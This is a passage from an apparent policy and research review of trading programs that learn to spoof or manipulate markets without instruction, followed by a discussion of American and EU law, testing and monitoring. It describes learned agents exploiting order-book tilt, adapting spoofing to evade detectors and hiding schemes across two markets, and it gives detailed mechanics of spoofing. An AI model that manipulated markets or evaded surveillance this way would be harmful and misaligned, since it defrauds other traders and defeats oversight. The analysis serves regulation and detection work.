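where q is the holding after the step and α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. Suppose the spread is 1.2 cents, about the average for Amazon, and the market maker holds two shares. Buying a third with a limit order earns half the spread, 0.6 cents, but raises the penalty from 4α to 9α. At α = 0.0012, the extra penalty cancels the immediate gain.

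A market maker that holds shares manipulates the order book by placing a large buy order. Other traders respond by buying, so the market maker's sell order at the next step is more likely to trade. As in Byrd's spoofing experiment, the designer does not give the agent a ready-made spoofing strategy.

García Arenas proves that manipulation is the best strategy for some range of α if the market meets these conditions:

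- Sell orders trade more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one.
- The more buy-heavy the book, the more often sell orders trade and the less often buy orders do.
- A large order makes the intended tilt more likely than it would otherwise be.
- Sell orders in buy-heavy books trade about as often as buy orders in sell-heavy books.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best strategy. For a single market maker, García Arenas calculated that strategy from estimated probabilities rather than training a program by trial and error. His claim that a program "will learn" to manipulate therefore means that it would do so if its training succeeded.

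### Tolerance for holding shares

A trader in a hurry to sell may gain nothing from manipulation. The table uses one-second estimates for Apple and Cisco to compare two ways of selling one unit within two seconds, starting in a sell-heavy order book. The comparison assumes that the large order always tilts the book.

| Chance of | Apple | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| A sale from two ordinary sell orders in a row | 22.3% | 2.1% |
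| A sale from one sell order after a large buy order | 19.1% | 3.8% |
| An unwanted purchase from the large buy order | 22.0% | 4.0% |

In Apple stock, placing the large buy order takes a second that the trader could have spent trying to sell, and that order is more likely to buy another unit than the later order is to sell one. In Cisco stock, where orders trade slowly and the order book stays imbalanced for longer, manipulation nearly doubles the chance of a sale, but the chance of an unwanted purchase is slightly higher than the chance of that sale.

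This is why tolerance for inventory matters. A market maker that strongly dislikes holding shares won't risk the purchase. A more tolerant one may want to buy, because it can earn half the spread on the purchase and the other half by selling quickly. García Arenas therefore reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would prefer the large order not to trade, whereas the 2023 paper used the term for both cases.

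He also derives a value of α above which the program can't learn to manipulate, but it is too high to offer much practical reassurance. For Amazon at one-second intervals, with one share held and a sell-heavy book, his formula gives about 0.11, nearly nine times the spread in dollars. He notes that a market maker with an α near the spread wouldn't be willing to make markets.

### Learning from its own orders

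Mizuta's program stopped manipulating when its trades no longer moved prices, so how firms train their programs matters a great deal. García Arenas thinks firms realistically train market-making programs offline, perhaps with some live experimentation, because learning entirely in the market is expensive. Under the settings he uses to simulate live learning, a program making one decision a second would act at random more than half the time for nearly three trading days, and would take about 20 trading days to bring that down to one time in a hundred.

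Offline training doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation. A firm might build a simulator from records in which sell orders trade faster when buy orders outweigh sell orders in the order book. If the simulator counts the program's own orders in that balance, the program can learn that placing a large buy order helps it sell. The builder might include those orders only to make the book accurate.

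Real trading programs use the information needed for this kind of manipulation. García Arenas cites a survey in which the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets found that trading algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with the tilt of the order book among the most important. A potential manipulator can therefore use the tilt, and other programs respond to it. The survey doesn't establish how many firms let programs learn their own order strategies, and the Financial Stability Board's complaint about poor data on firms' use of AI applies here too.

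### Finding the effect amid ordinary volatility

At realistic volatility, it would take tens of thousands of repetitions to distinguish the profit on Tsaknaki and colleagues' round trip from luck. The effect of the order book's tilt on whether an order trades is much easier to detect. In Apple shares, a sell order trades within a second 19.1 percent of the time in a buy-heavy book and 10.5 percent in a sell-heavy one. About 130 independent orders in each kind of book would be enough for that gap to reach twice its standard error. In Microsoft shares, where the gap is smaller, it would take about 570.

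The gain from the whole strategy is smaller than that gap suggests. By the same Apple estimates, a market maker that didn't care how many shares it held would trade in about 18.2 percent of seconds if it always posted one small order on the side more likely to trade. Alternating large buy and sell orders would raise that to 20.5 percent if each order tilted the book. A program that counted only completed trades would need to run each strategy for about 2,300 seconds to detect the difference.

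But most programs learn from profit, which also depends on the price of the shares they hold. The extra trades earn only 0.0135 cents a second on average. Suppose the program holds five shares and the price typically moves by one cent a second. It would have to try each strategy for about 1.1 million seconds, or 47 trading days, to detect the gain. A builder could remove most of this noise by rewarding the program for the spread it earns and ignoring later price changes. That is a sensible way to speed up training, but it would also make manipulation easier to learn.

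### Whether a false tilt works like a real one

García Arenas used Nasdaq data from April 2023 and intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. For all six shares at every interval, sell orders traded more often than buy orders in buy-heavy books and less often in sell-heavy ones. Sell orders in buy-heavy books and buy orders in sell-heavy books also traded at similar enough rates in 17 of the 18 combinations of share and interval. The exception was Microsoft at half a second.

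These results describe order books that were already imbalanced, usually for reasons unrelated to manipulation. A book can become buy-heavy because few shares are waiting to be sold, and a new sell order then has a shorter queue ahead of it. A large false buy order also makes the book buy-heavy, but it doesn't shorten the selling queue. The measured difference therefore probably overstates what a false order could achieve.

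His figures for market orders support this explanation. The table gives the chance that a sell order trades within one second, and the number of shares that market orders bought per second, calculated from his arrival rates and average order sizes.

| Share | Sell order trades, sell-heavy book | Sell order trades, buy-heavy book | Shares bought per second, sell-heavy | Shares bought per second, buy-heavy |
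|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10.5% | 19.1% | 8.7 | 32.7 |
| Amazon | 10.1% | 19.0% | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Cisco | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| Intel | 1.6% | 5.6% | 3.0 | 19.8 |
| Microsoft | 20.3% | 25.3% | 21.4 | 9.5 |
| Tesla | 26.2% | 32.2% | 70.4 | 20.5 |

When the book is buy-heavy, the volume of buying is higher in the first four shares but falls by more than half in Microsoft and Tesla, so García Arenas's statement that buying is heavier overall does not hold for those two. Their sell orders still trade more often, which a shorter selling queue would explain better than heavier buying. Comparing buy-heavy and neutral books with equally long selling queues would show how much of the effect remains.

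The model also assumes that the tilt outlasts the order that caused it. The large buy order is gone by the time the market maker tries to sell, so the tilt remains only if other traders have added buy orders and left them there. García Arenas argues that traders can't react instantly. But the shortest interval he tests is half a second, which is long for a fast trading program, and he doesn't measure how order books behave after someone cancels a large order.

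He calculates instead how reliable the tilt would have to be for his proof to apply. For most of the shares, a large order would need to produce the intended tilt at the next step between 50 and 80 percent of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it would need to do so between 80 and 96 percent of the time. Manipulation could still be profitable if the tilt were less reliable, because the conditions in the proof are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-second Cisco example, a large order would improve the chance of a sale even if it tilted the book only about a third of the time.

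Evidence from actual spoofing is more direct. García Arenas cites a study of the Korea Exchange that had records of who placed each order and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits. In 2015, an American jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose purpose-built program placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. Prosecutors put his profit at about $1.4 million in less than three months. In 2020, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered JPMorgan to pay $920 million for years of spoofing in metals and Treasury futures. People designed these schemes, so the cases aren't evidence of what a program would learn by itself, but they show that enough real traders respond to false orders to make spoofing profitable.

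### When two market makers learn

Another market maker that learns might react to the manipulation or join in. García Arenas used the Nasdaq estimates to simulate a cautious market maker (α = 0.0001) and a more tolerant one (α = 0.00001). In the first version, each trained separately as if the other didn't exist. In the second, they continued learning together through Q-learning. The table gives the average number of manipulative sequences in 50 one-second steps for Amazon, with the cautious market maker's figure first.

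| Starting holdings | Each alone | Trained separately | Learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 25.2, 29.3 | 27.0, 29.6 | 22.5, 29.2 |
| Both four units | 14.9, 18.5 | 17.1, 19.0 | 12.7, 19.3 |
| Four units and minus four | 14.8, 18.8 | 17.5, 19.4 | 12.0, 18.2 |

The figures for each trader alone are reordered here because the published order seems to be a mistake. As published, the cautious trader starting alone with four units manipulates 14.8 times in one column and 18.5 times in another, although its situation is the same in both. Listing the cautious trader's three results first and then the tolerant trader's three removes the mismatch.

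Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, describe the programs that learned together as coordinating, because one leaves more of the large orders to the other and benefits from the imbalance those orders create. At half-second intervals, when both start with four units, the cautious trader's manipulative sequences fall from about 14.5 when it trades alone to 1.2 when it trades with the other.

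With the columns in the corrected order, however, learning together slightly reduces the total manipulation in the table. The tolerant trader manipulates about as much as before, so competition doesn't stop it either. In the simulation, the two traders' orders don't compete for the same customers. Such competition might have reduced the profit further.

### Estimates from a cryptocurrency exchange

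*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses Coinbase order data to estimate how far misleading orders could move prices. Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network on a million limit orders to predict the distribution of mid-price changes over the next second. The network's inputs are the spread and recent order flows, with less weight on older orders and on those far from the mid price.

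Fabre and Challet then tested about 88 million orders from four days of trading. For each large buy order, they asked whether it would have helped someone trying to sell $100 of cryptocurrency at the best ask. If the price didn't rise far enough within a second, the seller would have to use a market order and pay a fee of 0.05 percent. If the large buy order traded, the seller would have to sell everything it had bought and pay the fee on that too. They flagged an order as suspicious if it lowered the seller's expected cost, and treated large sell orders the same way.

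By this measure, 31 percent of orders worth at least $4,500 could have been profitable spoofs. This doesn't estimate how many traders were spoofing, because an order qualifies however small the expected saving. Fabre and Challet also had no confirmed cases to check the flags against. In the table, a basis point is a hundredth of a percent, and the last column gives the average price move in the order's favour over the following second.

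| Large orders | Average size | Distance from best price | Price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $25,291 | 7.45 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
| Not flagged | $15,980 | 4.06 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

The price moved three times as far after flagged orders, but a move of 0.15 basis points is worth only 0.15 cents on a $100 sale. Most of the possible saving comes from avoiding a market order and its 5-cent fee. If a false order of average size traded by accident, the seller would pay a fee of about $12.65 to sell what it had bought. Ignoring the spread, a 0.4 percent chance of this would cancel the saving, even if the false order guaranteed that the seller avoided the 5-cent fee.

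The 31 percent figure depends heavily on how the network estimates rare price moves. The network uses a skewed bell curve, but real returns have fat tails, so it may well understate the risk to a spoofer. Fabre and Challet also assume that an order trades either completely or not at all, which instead exaggerates the loss when only part of a large order trades.

None of the large flagged orders was at the best price, and Fabre and Challet argue that this challenges models like the one Cartea and colleagues use. But their method makes this result likely, because orders at the best price have the highest risk of an expensive accidental fill. García Arenas makes nearly the opposite assumption in his main model, where at most one unit of the large order can trade. Fabre and Challet's assumption overstates the danger of spoofing at the best price, while García Arenas's understates it. The Korean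 study gives Fabre and Challet some independent support, since it found that spoofers placed their false orders deep in the book.

Fabre and Challet's estimate of price impact has the same weakness as the Nasdaq estimates. Traders may place large buy orders because they already expect the price to rise, and a network trained on past orders can wrongly attribute the rise to the orders. Fabre and Challet also date their data inconsistently, to December 2022 in one place and December 2024 in another. If they trained the network on data from 2022 and tested it on data from 2024, changes in the market could have made its estimates less accurate.

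### Costs and penalties

The gain in the Nasdaq model is small per share. In the Apple example, alternating large orders earns an extra 0.0135 cents a second, or about $3.16 over a trading day if one unit is one share. A firm could increase that gain by using larger units and trading many stocks, though larger orders would be harder to fill. The gain also shrinks with the spread, and García Arenas proves that manipulation disappears as the spread approaches zero.

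The model leaves out a potentially important cost. It assumes that the mid price is equally likely to rise or fall whatever the tilt, although García Arenas acknowledges that tilt helps predict price changes. He argues that including this effect would make manipulation more profitable. That may be right when the market maker has created the tilt itself. But a manipulation can also begin with a large buy order in a book that is sell-heavy because of real selling pressure. If that order trades, the price is likely to fall soon afterwards, reducing the value of what the market maker has just bought.

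Legal penalties would exceed the gain from manipulation in many cases, but they affect what a program learns only if its reward includes them. The model has no fines, and no exchange can stop the trader, so nothing discourages the market maker from completing 25 or more manipulative sequences in 50 seconds. Trading at that rate would stand out in a real market, but a program trained in a simulator without surveillance would not have learned to avoid it and could continue until someone intervened.

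### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

An outside researcher probably could not identify a learned trader that had started spoofing without instruction. Fabre and Challet had no data on who placed each order. They often saw groups of flagged orders of similar, round sizes within a very short time, which suggests a single trader, but honest market makers also place several orders at once. The order that the spoofer wants to trade may have been in the book long before the false one appeared.

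The two orders may be in different markets. In Fabre and Challet's model, large Bitcoin orders changed the predicted price of Ether, another cryptocurrency, much more reliably than Ether orders changed the predicted price of Bitcoin. A trader could therefore place false orders in Bitcoin and profit in Ether, and anyone watching only one of the two order books would see only half of the scheme.

Regulators can obtain traders' identities, but they can't tell from a sequence of orders whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it. To find out, they would also need the program's reward, its training records and the instructions its builders gave it. The firm itself might not know, particularly if the program made money and nobody examined how. So a lack of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that programs that learn to trade don't manipulate real markets.

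## Responsibility when nobody intended the manipulation

Whether anyone broke the law by spoofing can depend on whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it. In 2010, the US Congress defined spoofing on futures markets as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices those markets, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough. A firm whose program learned to place and cancel misleading orders, as Byrd's program did, could truthfully say that none of its staff intended this.

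### The gap in American law

Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, asked what would happen if a self-learning program did something that would be illegal for a human trader, and the people who built and ran it were at worst careless. Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the commission's powers and found that most of them depend on somebody's state of mind.

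| Conduct | State of mind the CFTC must prove |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel, beyond recklessness |
| Price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| Wash trading (taking both sides of a trade) | Knowledge, and intent to avoid real market risk |
| Fraud-based manipulation | Intent or recklessness |
| Disrupting trading at the close | Intent or recklessness |
| Buying above the best offer or selling below the best bid | None |
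| Failing to supervise staff | None, but the supervision must have been unreasonable |

The only trading offence that does not require proof of a mental state cannot occur on an exchange that automatically matches the best prices, so it cannot be used against most trading programs.

Earlier cases didn't expose the gap because people had left evidence of their plans. When the CFTC pursued the trading firm Optiver over oil prices, it had records of traders talking about "hammering" the price, and the firm paid $14 million. An AI trader that learned to manipulate prices in training leaves no such record. The CFTC can also infer intent from circumstances, such as unusual trades with no economic purpose, but it normally infers the intent of a person who chose the trades.

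An intent requirement also favours firms that don't check what their programs do. Even if their programs do the same damage, a firm that never checks has a better defence than one that discovers spoofing and carries on, because the CFTC can use the second firm's knowledge as evidence of intent.

The rule against fraud-based manipulation closes part of the gap, because it covers reckless conduct and doesn't require any effect on prices. Mizuta and Byrd published their experiments after Scopino wrote, so a builder who now trains a profit-seeking program to place and cancel orders, and never checks it for spoofing, has had some warning. The CFTC could argue that ignoring that warning was reckless. But the rule doesn't cover negligence, and a small firm that had never heard of the experiments might only be negligent.

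A pump and dump raises a second difficulty, since it can consist entirely of genuine purchases and sales. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018) notes that federal appeals courts disagree on whether trading alone can ever be illegal stock market manipulation. Mizuta's program sent no false messages and cancelled no orders, so if trading alone can't be illegal manipulation, its strategy might be lawful even if its builder had planned it.

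*The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Michael Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, raises the prospect of a wider breakdown in the law. Benchmark manipulation shows why this is plausible, since the program that Shearer and Rauterberg trained needed only ordinary orders. But this case is easier for a court than Byrd's in one respect, because the program's reward included the contract's payoff and so left a written record of what the builder wanted it to increase. That record doesn't prove that the builder wanted manipulation, but a builder who rewards a program for a higher benchmark will struggle to claim that the manipulation was a surprise.

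### Whether a program can supply the intent

The gap would close if courts could find intent in the program, or attribute it to the firm based on the program's behaviour. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in general terms in *The Phantom Agent* that the problem of AI and intent disappears once lawyers treat intent as a practical tool. They say courts routinely infer intent, attribute it to others and use fictions about it to assign blame and manage risk in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law.

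Like an AI trader, a company has no mind, but the law still holds it responsible for intentional wrongs, usually by treating an employee's intent as the company's. Treating a strategy learned by an AI trader as the company's intent would go further, and a court might hesitate to do so in a criminal case.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the computer scientists Ward, Toni and Everitt (2024) propose precise definitions of intention that apply to reinforcement learners and language models. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted and that attributing intent to such systems is contentious.

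An investigator may be able to test for spoofing without a full theory, by retraining the program in a copy of its market where other traders can't see its waiting orders. If the program stops placing large buy orders while it holds shares, those orders were probably worthwhile because they misled other traders. Mizuta's comparison, with price impact switched on and off, was a test of this kind. The investigator would need the firm's code, its training settings and a believable simulator, and the firm's lawyers would dispute all three.

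Donald, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proposes a cheaper approach, in which trading behaviour that indicates manipulative intent with very high probability would trigger a legal presumption of that intent. The trader, who knows most about the strategy, would then have to explain the behaviour.

That threshold is hard to reach with order data. Fabre and Challet's method flagged 31 percent of large orders as possible profitable spoofs, so a presumption based on it would force many honest traders to defend themselves. Byrd's detector was far more accurate on simulated data, with about 7 mistakes per 100,000 examples. But if it kept that error rate in a real market where only one sequence in 100,000 was spoofing, and most of the mistakes were false alarms, it would still flag about seven honest traders for every spoofer.

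### Europe's test of effects

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends much less on intent. Its Article 12 sets out several forms of manipulation, with different conditions.

| Conduct | Condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Orders or trades that give misleading signals or fix an artificial price | The effect, or the likelihood of it |
| Orders or trades that use deception | The deception, and an actual or likely effect on price |
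| Spreading false or misleading information | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
| Supplying false or misleading data for a benchmark | The same |
| Otherwise manipulating a benchmark's calculation | No stated mental element |

The article expressly includes algorithmic strategies that place, change or cancel orders with these effects. A trader accused of giving misleading signals or creating an artificial price can avoid liability by proving that they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator has accepted. Criminal law is narrower, because a separate EU directive only requires member states to criminalize manipulation that is serious and intentional.

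Byrd's spoofing learner would fit the first row fairly well, whatever its builder intended, because its orders signalled demand that didn't exist. The "ought to have known" standard would also matter for his later program, whose language model sometimes invented facts in its posts. A firm that publishes a language model's market claims unchecked has reason to expect that some will be false.

Mizuta's program is a harder case. An honest investor's large purchase also raises the price, but it reflects real demand, so the regulator would have to explain what made this price artificial. The timing of the program's trades would be the main evidence, and the regulator might still end up arguing about purpose. The programs that traded too little in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's collusion experiments probably fall outside Article 12, since they misled nobody.

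### What conduct regulators require

The EU's binding technical standards for algorithmic trading come close to requiring firms to look for unprompted manipulation. Firms must test an algorithm away from live trading, before using it and after substantial changes, and make sure it doesn't behave in unintended ways. They must also run automated surveillance for manipulation and be able to cancel all their orders at once. National authorities such as the Dutch AFM enforce these standards, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) promotes consistent supervision. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In August 2025, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of how trading firms were applying them, with examples of good and bad practice but no new rules.

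American regulators rely more on general duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct market access to maintain risk controls. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, requires its members to register the people mainly responsible for designing their share-trading algorithms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed testing rules for automated futures traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges.

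American regulators' more recent statements on AI are mostly guidance. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing duties apply when they use AI. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to harm investors or markets, but it created no new obligation. The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on predictive technology in June 2025, though that rule concerned conflicts of interest with clients. None of these steps changed American law's intent requirement for spoofing.

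### Liability for failing to test or supervise

Scopino's preferred remedy was an existing CFTC rule that requires registered firms to supervise their staff diligently. The CFTC can enforce it without proving any underlying manipulation. In 2001, it settled with LFG, a futures broker, over customer orders that resembled wash trades. The CFTC concluded that they apparently weren't, but that they were unusual enough that LFG should have asked about them. LFG also had no written procedures for monitoring such accounts. By the same reasoning, a firm could be liable for ignoring a program whose orders looked like spoofing, even if nobody intended to spoof.

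Scopino acknowledged that the rule has weaknesses. It covers only registered firms, and injured traders can't sue under it. Most past cases also involved some other violation, so a court might resist a claim based on poor supervision alone. He therefore suggested an explicit duty to monitor trading programs, or liability for negligence when a registered firm's program disrupts the market. Congress had already made commodity advisers and fund operators liable for some kinds of fraud without proof of intent. In *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*, Scopino (2015) also called on regulators to draw on academic research into who should be liable for wrongdoing by automated intermediaries.

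An example shows how the choice of rule affects a firm's decision to test. Suppose an untested program has a 10 percent chance of learning to manipulate. Testing costs $1 million and reduces the chance to 2 percent. The penalty is $50 million, the regulator detects every case, and nobody at the firm knows about the manipulation. The table gives the firm's expected cost.

| Liability rule | Without testing | With testing |
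|---|---|---|
| Only for intent | $0 | $1 million |
| For negligence | $5 million | $1 million |
| For any manipulation | $5 million | $2 million |

If liability requires intent, testing is a pure expense. Negligence and strict liability both make testing worthwhile, but only if detection is reasonably likely. If the regulator caught one case in ten, testing would pay for itself only if the penalty exceeded $100 million under negligence or $125 million under strict liability.

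Under strict liability, the regulator doesn't have to argue over how much testing was enough, but careful firms could still be held liable, and a few might give up harmless learned programs. A negligence rule is less risky for careful firms, provided the regulator explains what adequate testing involves. The experiments support a general duty to test because they show that the danger is foreseeable, but they don't yet provide a standard that a court could apply.

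### Trials before release

A trial on recorded prices isn't enough, as Mizuta's comparison showed. The trial market also needs traders who can fall for the scheme being tested, such as traders who react to the order book for spoofing and trend followers for a pump and dump. If a regulator prescribed a single official market, firms could tune their programs to pass in it. A program that wouldn't manipulate a real market could also fail by exploiting a quirk of an unrealistic simulator, so a failed trial should lead to an investigation before anyone assigns blame.

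Programs that keep learning need repeated testing. Suppose a firm retrains its program every week but tests only the first version, and each training run independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a program that manipulates. The chance that at least one of the other 51 versions that year manipulates is about 93 percent. Weekly testing would be a real burden for a small firm, though much of the work could be automated.

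Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, also argue that one-time approval doesn't suit systems that continue to change. They propose four layers of oversight:

- software beside each model that can enforce limits within milliseconds
- controls that cover all of a firm's models
- systems run by regulators that look for harmful patterns across firms
- checks by independent auditors

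In a case study, the layers isolated spoofing that had emerged among several trading programs. The regulators' layer could be particularly useful when a scheme spans two markets or two firms, but it would require firms to hand over anonymised data about how their models behave. Trading firms guard that information closely, and a leak could let rivals exploit an honest strategy.

### Limits on actions and monitoring

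Blocking the surplus buy orders that Byrd's learner used to spoof would barely affect honest traders. A cap on order size would affect them more, because large investors would have to split their orders. Neither limit would stop a program like Mizuta's, which manipulated prices just by buying and selling.

A minimum time before cancellation is more expensive, because market makers cancel orders when new information makes the old price wrong. Suppose a market maker in Amazon shares earns half of a 1.2-cent spread on each share traded, and a one-second minimum exposes one trade in ten to an extra loss of 2 cents per share. That costs 0.2 cents per share on average, so the market maker would have to widen the spread to about 1.6 cents to earn the same. The rule also wouldn't stop the strategy in García Arenas's model, because the strategy's large orders can stay in the book for a second or more.

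Monitoring leaves honest strategies alone until something looks wrong, but it has limits. Researchers have found that learned spoofing can adapt to a detector, though the changes make the spoofing less effective. The traders around Byrd's corrected learners continued to lose heavily, so a low detector score shouldn't end an inquiry. A regulator could watch for such losses as well as for suspicious orders. Honest traders' counterparties often lose money too, so losses would work better as a reason to ask questions than as proof.

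### Changing what pays

An exchange can also change its rules so that manipulation earns less, which avoids the question of intent. But hiding the best price level stopped spoofing in one of Wang and colleagues' simulated markets and did more harm than good in another. An exchange would need to know which kind of market it runs, and that could change from week to week.

A fee on cancelled orders could fall mainly on traders who aren't spoofing, though it seems a more direct deterrent. In the hour of exchange data that Balch and colleagues used, about 14 new orders were cancelled for every one that was not. If all orders were the same size, a fee of a tenth of a cent per cancelled share would cost a trader who cancelled at that rate about 1.4 cents per share traded, which is more than Amazon's whole spread. Byrd's spoofer, at its most profitable, would have to cancel about 80,000 orders of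 1,500 shares each in a day before the same fee used up its profit.

Benchmarks offer more room for improvement. If a benchmark averaged 400 trades instead of 40, a manipulator would need a contract roughly ten times as large to profit. But a benchmark based on more trades may include older prices, which makes it less useful to people who need the price at a particular moment.

A firm can keep the contract's payoff out of the program's reward without waiting for the exchange to act. An auditor could confirm this by reading the code. This approach would suit a program that trades for its own profit better than one that hedges the contract, because a hedging program has to take the contract into account.
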